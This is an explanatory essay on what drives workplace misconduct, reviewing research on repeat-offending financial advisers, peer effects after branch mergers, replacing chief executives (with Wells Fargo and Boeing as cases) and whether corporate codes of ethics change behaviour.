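Psychologists have mostly studied smaller decisions than the ones that end in scandals. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, the 2010 meta-analysis of this research by Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, added "cases" to the apples and barrels of Treviño's earlier experiment. Cases are the moral issues themselves, which differ, for instance, in how much harm a bad choice would do and how obvious that harm is. They fit neither the agency theory nor the structural theory very well, because the same accountant in the same firm might refuse to hide a safety defect but agree to move a sale from January to December.

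The researchers were surprised that several factors predicted people's actual behaviour better than they predicted people's stated intentions. They suggest that psychologists have relied too heavily on an "ethical calculus", in which people weigh up a choice before making it, and should also allow for an "ethical impulse". If some misconduct is impulsive, studies that ask only about intentions may underestimate how much personality or the workplace matters.

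*The who, when, and where of unethical choices*, a conference paper on the same question, reports that people with more advanced moral reasoning made fewer unethical choices. So did people who were less Machiavellian (less willing to manipulate others for their own ends) and people who believed that outcomes depend on their own actions. People who regarded moral rules as relative made more unethical choices. These findings support the agency theory, since people carry such traits from one job to the next, at least to some extent.

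Job satisfaction was also linked to more ethical choices, but it is much harder to classify as individual or structural. Researchers measure it by asking the individual, but an employee may be unhappy because of an impossible target or a bullying manager. Job satisfaction may therefore partly reflect the workplace rather than the person. Misconduct may also reduce job satisfaction, as people who have to deceive customers all day may come to dislike their jobs.

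### Advisers who offend again

Egan and colleagues built a database of all American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015, who made up about a tenth of employment in finance and insurance. They found that about 7 per cent of the advisers had a record of misconduct and that roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. In a 2016 draft, Egan and colleagues reported that advisers with a record were five times as likely to commit new misconduct as the average adviser.

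The agency theory predicts repeat offending, but repeat offending is weaker evidence for the theory when an adviser stays at the same firm, because his employer, pay scheme and probably his kind of clients are the same both times. A better test would follow him to a different sort of firm. About half of advisers lose their jobs after misconduct, and according to the draft, 44 per cent of those find another job in the industry, so about 22 of every 100 advisers with new misconduct move to a new firm. But the firms that hire them tend to have bad records and pay less, so many of these advisers don't move to a very different setting.

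The share of advisers with a record of misconduct varies widely between firms. At some of the largest, it is more than 15 per cent, over twice the industry average. Misconduct is also more common at firms that serve ordinary households, and in counties with high incomes, low levels of education and many elderly people. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms "specialise" in misconduct and look for customers who are unlikely to notice it, while others use a clean reputation to attract customers who would. On this view, the first kind of firm has little reason to dismiss offenders.

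A firm may also want an offender's clients. *Misconduct and market implications* (2026) points out that advisers have considerable power over their employers because much of the money they manage follows them when they change firms. The article divides the main causes of financial misconduct into the individual's characteristics, the influence of co-workers and the effects of the firm. To separate the influence of co-workers from the other two causes, researchers needed a situation in which advisers got new colleagues without choosing them.

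### What happened when branches merged

Stratton Oakmont, an American investment firm, had a reputation for fraud before it was forced out of the industry. Many of its advisers moved to other firms, where their new coworkers soon began to commit similar frauds. In a 2015 draft of their study, Dimmock and colleagues use this case to explain why it is hard to prove that coworkers influence each other's conduct. The newcomers may have corrupted their coworkers, but dishonest people may also have chosen the same employers, or everyone at the new firms may have had the same temptations and weak supervision.

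Dimmock and colleagues therefore studied 483 mergers between firms that each had several branches. Suppose that Firms A and B merge, combining their two Atlanta offices and their two Boston offices. B's Atlanta advisers have a history of misconduct, while all the other advisers have clean records. A's Atlanta advisers now work with offenders, whereas A's Boston advisers have new colleagues with clean records. The researchers could check whether A's Atlanta advisers went on to offend more often than A's Boston advisers. Since both groups came from the same firm and went through the same merger, nothing that affected the whole of Firm A can explain a difference between them.

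The study measured the new colleagues' misconduct in the three years before the merger and each adviser's own misconduct in the three years after it, so the new colleagues' records could not reflect the influence of people they had not yet met.

Dimmock and colleagues found that, after a merger, advisers were 37 per cent more likely to commit misconduct if their new colleagues had a history of it (38 per cent in the draft paper). The increase is small in absolute terms. In the draft, about 1.8 per cent of advisers had a new offence on record in the three years after a merger, so a 37 per cent increase means a rise from, say, 1.6 to 2.2 per cent.

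The draft also tests several other explanations.

| Other explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern arose by chance | Assign advisers to the merged firm's branches at random, 5,000 times | The real estimate was more than seven standard deviations above the average of the random ones |
| Dishonest supervisors were responsible, not colleagues | Leave all supervisors out | Almost the same effect |
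| The offices had lax rules | Compare the acquiring firm's advisers with those of the firm it bought | No significant difference |
| Local conditions encouraged misconduct | Compare branches of the same firm in the same county | The effect remained significant |

To test whether lax rules caused the extra misconduct, Dimmock and colleagues assumed that the buyer's rules would survive in most combined offices. If lax rules were the cause, the extra misconduct should have appeared mainly among advisers from the acquired firm, whose rules had changed. But the buyer's own advisers were affected at least as much.

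Influence also seemed stronger when the offenders were close to the adviser in age or of the same ethnicity, and when they came from the larger of the two offices. We would expect this if misconduct spreads through personal contact. But these three results were significant only at the 10 per cent level, so they are much less certain than the main finding.

Some of the increase may have been in detection. Regulators and clients' lawyers may watch an office with a history of complaints more closely, and could then uncover misconduct that would have stayed hidden elsewhere. The comparison of supervisors and rules doesn't fully exclude this. Still, the study is much better evidence of influence than a finding that offenders often work together, which we would expect even if nobody influenced anybody.

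### Comparing a person's record with their colleagues'

The merger data seem at first to show that character matters much more than setting. In the draft, 15.19 per cent of the advisers who had offended in the three years before a merger offended in the three years after it, compared with 1.65 per cent of the others. A person's own record was therefore associated with a ninefold difference in risk, while new colleagues' records were associated with an increase of only about a third.

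But these figures aren't directly comparable as measures of character and setting. The ninefold difference isn't adjusted for the adviser's firm, age or experience. It includes the effect of character, but also of anything else about an adviser's situation that stayed the same after the merger, such as having elderly clients who rarely check their statements. The estimate for colleagues is designed to exclude most such influences, but it also excludes everything that all advisers in a firm share, including its pay scheme and senior management. Colleagues in one office are only part of the setting, and the study doesn't measure the effect of the rest.

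The finding on colleagues also does not clearly favour either theory. A bad colleague is an individual who makes choices, as the agency theory says, but he is also part of his colleagues' workplace. Hiring connects the two theories, because a firm that hires a dishonest adviser also changes the setting of everyone who works with him. Hiring him therefore does more harm than his own record suggests.

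Two of the researchers write in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Team Building and Teamwork* that honest employees rarely improve dishonest ones, and that bad behaviour seems easier to learn from co-workers than good behaviour. The 37 per cent figure can't establish this on its own, because it is the difference between advisers who met offenders and advisers who met colleagues with clean records. In principle, the offenders could have made one group worse or the honest colleagues could have made the other better. If good conduct does spread less easily, a firm can't expect to reform an offender by placing him in an honest office, and doing so puts that office at risk.

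### Firms that put staff under pressure

The merger study removed the effect of differences between firms to isolate the effect of colleagues. Ferraro, Cavicchini and Samila (2022), in *Under Pressure*, studied those differences across 925 companies listed on American stock markets. They used software to analyse what employees wrote about each company on Glassdoor, an employer-review website, and compared this with the company's violations of laws and regulations.

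Companies whose cultures put staff under pressure to perform paid more in fines. The researchers had predicted this from the sociologist Robert Merton's strain theory, which holds that people turn to illegitimate means when society urges them towards a goal they can't reach legitimately. The link was stronger in decentralised companies. The researchers had also expected the link to be weaker in companies with more formal rules, but found only partial support for this.

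These results agree with the word-game experiment, in which students with a hard target lied more often, and they concern violations by real companies. But the companies were not assigned their cultures at random. Pressure may lead to violations, or failing products may lead a firm both to pressure its staff and to break the law. Employees may also write harsher reviews after they read about a fine. And fines depend on how closely regulators watch an industry and how much they think a company can pay, as well as on what the company did. The study supports the structural theory, but it can't show how much fines would fall if a company relaxed its targets.

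### How much would removing the worst offenders help?

A company can replace employees who offend without first settling why they offended. In a hypothetical company, 100 employees cause 100 incidents in a year, and ten of them cause 40 of the incidents. The other 90 cause 60, or an average of two-thirds of an incident each. Replacing the ten with people like the other 90 would reduce the total to about 67. The cut is 33 per cent rather than 40 because the replacements would cause about seven incidents between them.

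In general, if a share *p* of the staff would cause a share *s* of future incidents, replacing them with people like the remaining staff cuts total incidents by a fraction (*s* − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

The company has to estimate *s*, which refers to the future, from past records. Some of the ten employees with the worst records really are worse than their colleagues, but others had a bad year, such as a salesman who happened to get several clients who complain about everything. Next year their luck, and therefore their records, will probably be closer to average even if the company does nothing, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose that without any intervention the ten would cause only 20 of next year's 100 incidents. The other 90 would then cause 80, or 0.89 each, and replacing the ten would cut incidents by just 11 per cent.

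Chance alone can make some employees look unusually prone to misconduct. If 100 identical employees each had an average of one incident a year, at random, the ten with the most incidents would have about 30 between them (assuming a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare independent events). Replacing those ten would achieve nothing. So if ten people account for 40 of 100 incidents, the company should compare 40 with the 30 expected by chance, not with the ten that an even split would give.

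A fall from 40 to 20 is also quite realistic. Suppose employees do differ, and their true rates follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for skewed quantities, with a mean of one and a shape parameter of two. The ten worst would then have about 37 incidents in the first year and about 19 in the second, even without any intervention. A company that dismissed them after the first year might easily credit the dismissals with the whole improvement.

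For the advisers, we can use the rate of later misconduct instead of guessing how much past misconduct was due to luck. Out of every 10,000 advisers in the merger data, 114 had offended in the previous three years, and 17 of these offended again in the next three. Of the other 9,886, 163 offended in those next three years. If firms had replaced all 114 with people like the others, the number of later offenders would have fallen from about 180 to 165, or by 9 per cent.

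The figures from Egan and colleagues imply a larger effect. If 7 per cent of advisers have a record and are five times as likely as average to commit new misconduct, they account for about 35 per cent of it, and replacing them all would cut new misconduct by 30 per cent.

| Whom the company replaces | Share of staff | Share of future misconduct | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented company, past record taken at face value | 10% | 40% | 33% |
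| Invented company, record partly due to chance | 10% | 20% | 11% |
| Advisers with an offence in the past three years (Dimmock and colleagues) | 1.1% | 9.6% | 9% |
| Advisers with any misconduct record (Egan and colleagues) | 7% | 35% | 30% |

The two estimates for advisers, 9 and 30 per cent, differ mainly because the higher one involves about six times as many dismissals. Many of the people dismissed would not have been caught offending again. In the merger data, 97 of the 114 had no further detected misconduct over the following three years. Both estimates cover only advisers who were still in the industry. Firms had already dismissed some offenders for good, so the estimates show what further dismissals might add, not what all dismissals achieve.

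The real effect could be larger or smaller because the formula leaves several things out. Dismissals may deter other employees, and they also remove the offenders' influence on colleagues. Suppose that a third of the remaining advisers work in offices where people with a record raise their risk by 37 per cent. If this influence ended when those people left, misconduct among the remaining advisers would fall by another 11 per cent. The total cut in the merger data would then be about 19 per cent instead of 9. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because bad habits can persist after the person who introduced them leaves, as Ashforth and Anand's account of corruption suggests.

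The assumption about replacements may also be too optimistic. A firm that specialises in misconduct will not recruit typical advisers, and even a typical adviser may behave worse after taking over the same clients and commission scheme. This would especially affect the 30 per cent estimate, because advisers with a record tend to work at the firms with the most misconduct.

### Police forces and companies

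Police forces face the same decision about officers with long records of complaints. Delve, a publication of McGill University's management faculty, describes research by Sarah Gordon on groups of Chicago police officers who had all taken part in severe misconduct. She found that the groups lasted longer when their members were closely tied to one another and when some members were more deeply involved than others. Beyond a certain point, however, both characteristics made a group more fragile, and members at its edge might leave and put the others at risk.

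Gordon advises managers to look for networks of misconduct rather than scapegoat one officer. This fits the evidence that advisers influence one another. An officer with many complaints who works mostly alone may matter less than one with fewer complaints who connects several others. But Gordon compares only groups that were involved in misconduct, so her research is better evidence of how long such groups survive than of why officers join them or whether breaking them up reduces misconduct overall.

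The results of removing police officers may not apply to companies, even when the formula is the same. Large police forces have thousands of officers who do similar work and deal with the public, which gives managers many complaints to compare. A force also earns nothing when an officer beats a suspect, whereas misconduct in a company may bring in revenue, and managers who benefit from it have a reason not to look for the offenders.

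The most serious corporate misconduct is also too rare for this kind of calculation. A company may have three major incidents in ten years, each involving different people. Because it has only one finance director at a time, it can't compare her with colleagues in the same job, so it can't easily tell whether a bad record is due to her, to bad luck or to the post. It would learn more by comparing her with her predecessors, as in the swap test.

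## Does replacing the leader reduce misconduct?

Companies often change their chief executive after a scandal, so there should be plenty of chances to compare leaders with their predecessors. People who say that replacing the leader works may mean that leaders lose their jobs over misconduct, that leaders influence how much misconduct there is, or that misconduct falls when a new leader takes over. Researchers know a good deal about who loses their job and something about leaders' influence, but they have hardly studied whether misconduct falls afterwards, which is what a board most needs to know.

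### Who loses their job

Two studies seem to contradict each other. Agrawal, Jaffe and Karpoff (1999), in *Management Turnover and Governance Changes following the Revelation of Fraud*, found little systematic evidence that firms facing suspicions or charges of fraud had unusually high turnover among senior managers or directors. But Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation*, reported that 93 per cent of the people responsible for misstated accounts lost their jobs.

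In the 1999 study, firms with a fraud seemed to change their managers and directors more often than other firms, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other attributes of the firms. As an invented example, suppose 40% of firms with a fraud change their chief executive within two years, compared with 25% of all firms. If 38% of firms with equally poor results but no fraud also do so, the fraud explains very little of the turnover.

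In the 2008 study, Karpoff and his co-authors tracked all 2,206 people whom American authorities identified as responsible in 788 enforcement actions between 1978 and 2006. They counted anyone who had left their employer by the end of the enforcement period. Some of these people might have left anyway, but their employers explicitly fired most of them, and 28 per cent faced criminal charges and penalties.

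Both results can therefore be right, because a firm may dismiss the two or three people whom the authorities name while its other managers and directors leave at about the rate expected in any firm with similar problems. The 93 per cent may also partly reflect how people get on the list, since a firm that has already blamed and fired someone gives investigators an obvious person to pursue.

Chief executives often keep their jobs after corporate misconduct is discovered. *Explaining CEO Retention in Misreporting Firms* (Beneish, Marshall and Yang, 2016) traced 427 chief executives whose firms had intentionally misreported their accounts, and 244 of them (57 per cent) stayed on after the misreporting became public. The paper also reviewed earlier studies, whose results depend heavily on which cases the researchers included.

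| Chief executives in the sample | Share who left |
|---|---|
| Firms that corrected innocuous errors | 8% |
| Founders still in charge when their firms had accounting irregularities | 29% |
| Firms that the American securities regulator charged with accounting fraud | 36% |
| The 427 firms with intentional misreporting | 43% |
| Firms with accounting irregularities | 49% |
| Those whom the regulator named in its court filings | 88% |

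The period over which researchers look for departures also matters. A recorded departure can be misleading, because some founders resign as chief executive but stay on as chair. In other cases, the board keeps the founder and uses the chief financial officer as a scapegoat.

### What a board gains from a dismissal

Beneish and colleagues argue that directors weigh the need to find a replacement at least as able as the chief executive against the consequences of keeping the current one. A company that keeps its chief executive may face more lawsuits and higher audit fees, and it loses a chance to show that it wants to restore its reputation.

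Whether a chief executive keeps his job therefore depends partly on things that have little to do with guilt. A poor record before the misreporting began raised the likelihood of dismissal by 17 per cent, and a ready replacement on the board raised it by about 15 per cent. Outside directors were about 15 per cent more likely to keep him if they had sold unusual amounts of their own shares while he was doing the same. Beneish and colleagues take the joint selling as a sign that the directors trusted him and had his private information.

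Investors also react to how a company handles the succession. Gangloff, Connelly and Shook (2015), in *Of Scapegoats and Signals*, studied chief executives who left after financial misstatements. Investors gained 3.85 per cent when the successor came from outside, and reacted worst when the company appointed an interim chief executive or named nobody. A company could win investors over by making the departing leader a scapegoat or by signalling a change of direction, but a compromise between the two was less successful.

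In a later article, Connelly, Shook and colleagues (2021) distinguish failures of competence from failures of integrity. Investors welcomed outsiders after both kinds of failure. After integrity failures they also liked interim appointments and disliked insider promotions, but after competence failures they were indifferent to either. The finding on interim leaders is hard to reconcile with the earlier one, since a deliberate misstatement is surely a failure of integrity. The preference for outsiders is more consistent across the two studies.

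A rise in the share price isn't evidence of better conduct, though. Investors may expect fewer lawsuits or better management, or expect other investors to be pleased. If scapegoating reassures investors, a board can benefit from dismissing someone who had little to do with causing the misconduct. This makes replacing the leader an attractive knee-jerk fix, a remedy that a company adopts soon after a scandal, before anyone has established why it happened.

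### How much leaders influence conduct

*Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) is the closest thing to a large test of what happens when companies swap senior managers. It tracked slightly over 500 managers across about 600 companies. Each manager worked for at least two large American companies between 1969 and 1999 and stayed at least three years at each. If both of a manager's companies borrow more after he arrives than they did under other people, he is probably the reason.

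Bertrand and Schoar modelled corporate policies using each company's lasting characteristics and changing circumstances, then added the identity of its managers. This raised the adjusted R², roughly the share of the differences in policy that a model accounts for, by more than four percentage points on average. Managers mattered most for policies such as acquisitions, diversification, dividends and cost-cutting.

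Bertrand and Schoar's study did not measure misconduct. If leaders can change how a company borrows and what it buys, they can probably also change how honestly it sells, but the study provides no estimate of that effect. It also doesn't establish whether managers impose their styles on companies or boards choose managers whose styles they already want. Bertrand and Schoar point out that if a company always wanted the same strategy, each new manager would continue the predecessor's style. Similarly, a hiring process that favours ruthless people would keep supplying ruthless managers.

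Davidson, Dey and Smith (2014) studied fraud directly in *Executives’ ‘Off-the-Job’ Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk*. They paid for background checks on executives and recorded any legal infractions, from traffic violations to drug charges and domestic violence, which they took as a sign of low self-control and disregard for the law. They also recorded ownership of expensive cars, boats and houses, which they took as a sign that the executive was not frugal.

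Chief executives and finance chiefs with a legal record were more likely to commit reporting fraud themselves, but a chief executive's record was unrelated to fraud by other insiders or to honest errors in the accounts. Chief executives with luxurious tastes were no more likely than frugal ones to commit fraud personally, but their firms had more fraud by other insiders and more honest errors, and the gap widened the longer the chief executive stayed. Some evidence linked the growing risk of fraud to weaker monitoring by the board, larger share-based incentives for executives and the appointment of a finance chief with similar tastes.

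Dismissing a chief executive removes the main risk if he is personally dishonest, but if the culture has become lax during his tenure, the finance chief he appointed, the incentives and the weakened board remain after he leaves. The evidence for this is limited, because background checks are expensive and the samples were small. The samples also included only frauds and errors that regulators had caught, and companies don't choose their executives at random. Davidson and colleagues report that their results held up in several tests of these last two problems.

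In a 2010 survey that asked 1,525 employees in 300 work units about their leaders, David Mayer, Maribeth Kuenzi and Rebecca Greenbaum found less misconduct in units with more ethical leaders. The leaders' effect was indirect, through the unit's ethical climate, meaning what its members believed about how they should behave at work. In *Leaders matter morally* (2019), Moore, Mayer and colleagues propose that ethical leaders also change how employees interpret a morally doubtful decision, and so what they do about it. They examined this across four studies.

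A survey can't establish whether ethical leadership came before a unit's honesty, since an honest unit may also make its leader look good. Employees also usually know their supervisors better than the chief executive. *How low does ethical leadership flow?* (Mayer, Kuenzi and colleagues, 2009) proposes that ethical leadership passes from top managers to supervisors and then to their groups. If so, a new chief executive influences most employees only by changing how supervisors behave or by replacing them.

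### Whether misconduct falls afterwards

Very few studies have examined whether a company breaks fewer rules after it replaces its leader. *Of Scapegoats and Signals* calls the lack of evidence on the presumed benefits of such changes surprising, but it studies investors. A decade later, *Sex, drugs, and . . . financial restatements?* (2025) still says that people commonly interpret dismissing a chief executive and appointing an outsider as a commitment to prevent a repeat, but a company can do both without reducing the risk.

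*Meet the new boss*, a thesis from Radboud University in the Netherlands, examines repeat misconduct. It presents the argument that a dismissal creates momentum for a company to change direction, and that the result depends on who takes over. The thesis proposes that successors from outside the company, and those with ties to charities, make repeat misconduct less likely. This is plausible, because an outsider has fewer old decisions to defend. But companies that appoint outsiders may also be the ones most serious about reform.

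A new leader's effect on misconduct is hard to measure. Regression to the mean can make any new leader look good after an unusually bad year. Closer scrutiny after a scandal may have the opposite effect, by uncovering the old leader's misconduct during the new one's tenure. According to *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance*, a new chief executive also takes three years to affect a company's performance. If conduct changes equally slowly, a study that stops after a year will mostly measure the predecessor's influence.

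Serious misconduct is also too rare for studies to detect small effects. Suppose that 20 per cent of companies that keep their leader seriously offend again within five years, compared with 15 per cent of those that replace theirs. A study would need about 900 companies of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Karpoff and colleagues had only 788 cases in total, although they included every American enforcement action for financial misrepresentation over almost 29 years. Detecting a fall from 20 to 10 per cent would require about 200 companies of each kind, so researchers could at least find out whether replacing the leader has a large effect.

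To test whether replacing the leader reduces misconduct, researchers would have to compare companies that replaced their leaders with companies that kept them after equally serious misconduct. They would also have to date each violation by when it happened rather than when someone discovered it. Departures due to illness or a fixed retirement age would be especially useful, since the board did not time them as part of a wider reform. Until someone does this, most of what we know about conduct after a change of leader comes from individual companies.

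### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, wanted each household to hold eight of its products. Branch staff with demanding sales targets opened accounts that customers had not asked for, possibly as many as 3.5 million by the bank's later estimate. Over about five years, the bank dismissed some 5,300 employees for improper sales. Replacing junior staff did not end the practice, because their successors had the same targets.

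In September 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million to two federal regulators and the city and county of Los Angeles. Its chief executive, John Stumpf, left the following month.

| Change at the top | What else changed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016: Tim Sloan, the bank's president, succeeded Stumpf | The bank had abolished product sales targets in its branches on 1 October, before Stumpf left | Abuses in car insurance and mortgages came to light, and in February 2018 the Federal Reserve stopped the bank from growing |
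| 2018: the bank agreed to replace four directors | The Federal Reserve limited the bank's assets to their level at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and controls | Two other regulators fined the bank $1 billion in April 2018, and Sloan left in March 2019 with the cap still in place |
| October 2019: Charles Scharf arrived from another bank, BNY Mellon, after a period under an interim chief executive | Scharf replaced much of the senior team and reorganised how the bank controlled risk | The bank paid $3 billion in 2020 over the old sales practices and faced a $3.7 billion order in 2022 over car loans, mortgages and deposit accounts; the Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025 |

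*Do Heads Roll?*, a study of chief executives whose companies face federal prosecution, mentions Stumpf's departure as a possible sign that leaders were starting to take responsibility. It adds that his case may have attracted attention only because such departures are rare.

It is hard to tell from this case what replacing Stumpf achieved. The bank abolished the sales targets while he was still in charge, so any later fall in fake accounts could be due to that decision. His successor, Sloan, had worked at the bank for almost three decades and had briefly supervised the head of its retail business. Sloan made changes, but 16 months into his tenure the Federal Reserve issued its order because it was not satisfied with the bank's controls.

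Scharf had better results, at least in the regulator's judgement. He was also in a different position, because the cap prevented the bank from growing however well it sold its products. This gave shareholders and directors a strong financial reason to support an expensive overhaul. Even so, the Federal Reserve kept the cap for more than five and a half years after he arrived. The Fed's decision to lift the cap shows that the bank had met conditions on governance and risk management, but it doesn't show how much misconduct there was. The large order of 2022 doesn't prove that Scharf failed to reduce misconduct, because much of the conduct had begun before his time.

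### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software that relied on a single sensor had repeatedly pushed the nose down. American prosecutors later charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), by misleading it about the software. They also prosecuted one former chief technical pilot, but a jury acquitted him.

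| Change at the top | What else changed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019: the board dismissed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, and David Calhoun took over in January 2020 | Boeing redesigned the software, created a safety committee on its board and had its engineers report to the chief engineer | Boeing agreed in January 2021 to pay $2.5 billion to defer prosecution; in January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight |
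| 2024: Calhoun, the chairman and the head of the airliner division left their posts, and Kelly Ortberg became chief executive in August | The FAA limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month and increased its inspections; Boeing agreed to buy Spirit AeroSystems, which makes the fuselages | The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, a judge dismissed the criminal case in November at the prosecutors' request, and Boeing completed the purchase in December |

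The panel was a door plug, which filled an unused emergency exit. Nobody on the Alaska Airlines flight died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug so that others could repair some rivets, and had put it back without the four bolts meant to hold it in place. Boeing's procedures required a record of the removal, but nobody had made one. In 2025 the Board attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and also criticised the FAA.

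Calhoun had been in the job for four years by then, long enough to make a difference. But he had sat on Boeing's board since 2009, throughout the development of the 737 MAX, so he was hardly a new influence. A panel of outside experts began examining Boeing's safety culture in 2023, before the door plug came off. It reported in February 2024 that senior managers and other employees viewed that culture quite differently, and it doubted that employees trusted the company's systems for reporting problems.

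The door plug failure is evidence that replacing Muilenburg did not correct the wider weaknesses in how Boeing supervised its work. It is weaker evidence that the same misconduct recurred, because the earlier case involved a decision about what to tell a regulator about software, while the four missing bolts were a manufacturing failure in which nobody seems to have intended to deceive anyone. We can't know whether a different successor would have corrected the weaknesses in supervision.

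Ortberg came from outside Boeing and had run the aerospace supplier Rockwell Collins. The FAA's decision to allow more production suggests it had more confidence in the factory by late 2025. But as at Wells Fargo, a new leader, a regulator's limit on growth and a reorganisation came at about the same time. Serious accidents are also so rare that a year or two without one would be likely even if little had changed.

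### When a new leader helps

In *Toxic Corporate Culture* (2018), Benjamin van Rooij and Adam Fine examine Wells Fargo, the oil company BP and the carmaker Volkswagen. They conclude that repairing a toxic culture takes more than a new leader or new incentives. A company also has to change the structures, values and practices that enable violations and hinder compliance. BP, for example, got a new chief executive in 2007, two years after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 more.

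Van Rooij and Fine chose three notorious companies, so we can't tell from their cases how often a new leader reduces misconduct. Still, their conclusion fits the other evidence. Leaders influence a company largely through what they reward and whom they appoint, and those incentives and appointees remain in place when the leader leaves.

A successor is therefore more likely to help if he has power over targets and promotions. At Wells Fargo, a new chief executive who praised honesty but kept the product quotas would have left branch staff in the same position. He would have needed to change the quotas and stop promoting the regional managers whose branches produced the most suspicious sales. If the board ties a successor's bonus to the old measure of growth, making such changes will cost him money.

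A new leader also needs a mandate from outside the existing management. Companies usually provide one by hiring an outsider, but he still depends on the directors who appointed him, and they may only want a quick end to the bad publicity. At Wells Fargo, the Federal Reserve could refuse to lift the cap until it was satisfied with the bank's controls, so managers who disliked Scharf's changes could not just wait for the public to lose interest. An insider could have similar backing and would know the company better, but he may have to reverse decisions he once approved.

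Replacing a leader can reduce misconduct only if that leader helped cause it or made it harder to stop. A board can investigate this by checking when the misconduct began and whether it was worse in the parts of the company that the leader controlled. Wells Fargo's independent directors examined the chief executive John Stumpf's role in a report published in April 2017, six months after he left. They traced improper sales back to at least 2002, five years before he became chief executive, and criticised him for being too slow to question a sales model that he had long supported. His departure removed one of the model's defenders, but thousands of other people had already learned to work by it before he became chief executive.

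## Do codes of ethics change behaviour?

A company can send a code of ethics to all its employees on the same day, whereas a new chief executive influences most of them only through other managers. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) defines a code as a formal document, written by and for a company, that prescribes how its managers and employees should behave on a range of issues. It cites a 2004 count in which 52.5 per cent of the world's 200 largest companies had one. A code costs little compared with a new pay scheme, which makes it an obvious choice for a company that responds to misconduct without much thought.

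Having a code seems to make little difference on its own. Misconduct is less common where companies enforce their codes, although most of the evidence comes from surveys. In experiments, promising to do one specific honest thing has reduced cheating a little, but general moral reminders have failed to reduce it in large tests.

### How a code might work

Some employees break rules because they don't know them. A purchasing manager whose supplier offers him football tickets may wonder whether they count as a bribe. A code with a limit on gifts would answer the question, but only if he reads and understands it. In *The Code of Conduct Conundrum*, published by OCEG, an organisation for compliance and risk professionals, a consultant who assessed the codes of half of the Fortune 50 companies in 2005 recalls that all of them required more than a twelfth-grade reading level, while the average for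 the workforce was eighth grade.

The philosopher John Ladd objected in 1985 that the people who most need a code won't follow it, and that good people already know what they ought to do. His objection is convincing for embezzlement, which every accountant knows to be wrong, but less so for the football tickets.

A code might also work by reminding employees of rules they already know, or by having them sign a promise to follow those rules. To work, a reminder has to come when an employee is about to act, and he probably won't be thinking about an annual email on the code when he fills in an expense claim. A signature only helps if he dislikes breaking his word and the promise is clear enough for him to notice when he breaks it.

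Finally, a code can justify punishment. A company that dismisses a salesman for misleading customers can point to the rule he signed. This could deter even the people Ladd had in mind, who may not care about ethics but do care about their jobs, but only if the company detects violations and its managers are willing to punish the best salesman as well as the worst. The British human resources body CIPD therefore advises employers to enforce their codes consistently across all employees.

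### Why 79 studies disagree

Kaptein and Schwartz collected 79 empirical studies of whether codes work.

| Finding | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Significant positive effect | 28 | 35% |
| Weak positive effect | 13 | 16% |
| No significant effect | 26 | 33% |
| Mixed results | 11 | 14% |
| Negative effect | 1 | 1% |

Of the 79 studies, 28 found that codes had a significant benefit and one found significant harm. If codes never had any effect and every study were sound, about two would find each result by chance. So either some codes help or many of the studies are biased towards finding a benefit.

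There is good reason to suspect bias, because 61 per cent of the studies relied on people's opinions of practice in their own organisations. In one survey from 1980, 91 per cent of managers were satisfied with their company's code, but some of them may have helped write it. Only four studies used more or less objective data, such as legal actions or the amount of misconduct on record. In the most elaborate of these, Mathews examined 485 American manufacturers and the civil actions that four federal agencies brought against them between 1973 and 1980. Companies with codes did slightly better, but the difference was not significant.

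Even Mathews's result is hard to interpret, because a company that expects legal trouble has an extra reason to adopt a code. Codes could therefore look useless in her data even if they helped. Following the same company before and after it adopts a code would avoid part of this problem, but researchers have rarely done so. Kaptein and Johan Wempe made this comparison at Schiphol, the Dutch airport, where damage to company vehicles fell by 25 per cent in the six months after a new code. Without a comparison airport, we can't tell how much of the fall was due to the code. Enthusiasm for a new code also tends to fade, so six months may be too short to show whether the effect lasts.

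Researchers also differ in what they expect a code to achieve. Ford and colleagues described a boss who makes a large error in a report, asks an employee to sign the wrong version and tells him to destroy the correct figures. Some participants learned that the company's code granted an amnesty to anyone who told the boss's superior the truth, while others learned that the code didn't cover the subject. The two groups' decisions differed by only 3 per cent, and the researchers concluded that codes are not very effective. Kaptein and Schwartz reply that the experiment showed only that the boss had more influence than the code. That is a fair reply for small lapses, but when managers order the misconduct, as they often do in the worst scandals, a code is useful only if it can overcome the boss's influence.

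Counting results this way also gives a small classroom exercise the same weight as a survey of thousands, and a small study may miss a real effect because it has too few participants. Many of the researchers recorded only whether a company had a code, not what was in it. Valentine and Fleischman, for example, studied the effect of codes on social diversity without checking whether the codes mentioned diversity.

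### Having a code and enforcing it

The effect of a code may depend on what the company does with it, which would help explain several of the conflicting results. In an in-basket exercise with students, codes had an effect only when breaking them carried sanctions. The one negative result came from the Ethics Resource Center, an American research organisation, which found in 1994 that employees had a worse view of ethical behaviour at work if their company had a code but nothing to support it. Their view was better if the company also had an ethics office and training.

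The 2010 meta-analysis by Kish-Gephart and colleagues supports this explanation. Across the studies they pooled, having a code had no detectable effect on unethical choices, but people made fewer unethical choices where the organisation enforced its code. Pooling makes the first finding much more informative than a null result from one small study.

The finding on enforcement may partly reflect the effect of cheating on how employees rate enforcement. Researchers often measure enforcement by asking employees whether they think the company enforces its rules, and an employee who has watched colleagues cheat without consequences will naturally say no. A company that punishes violations also tends to differ in other ways, such as having more careful managers.

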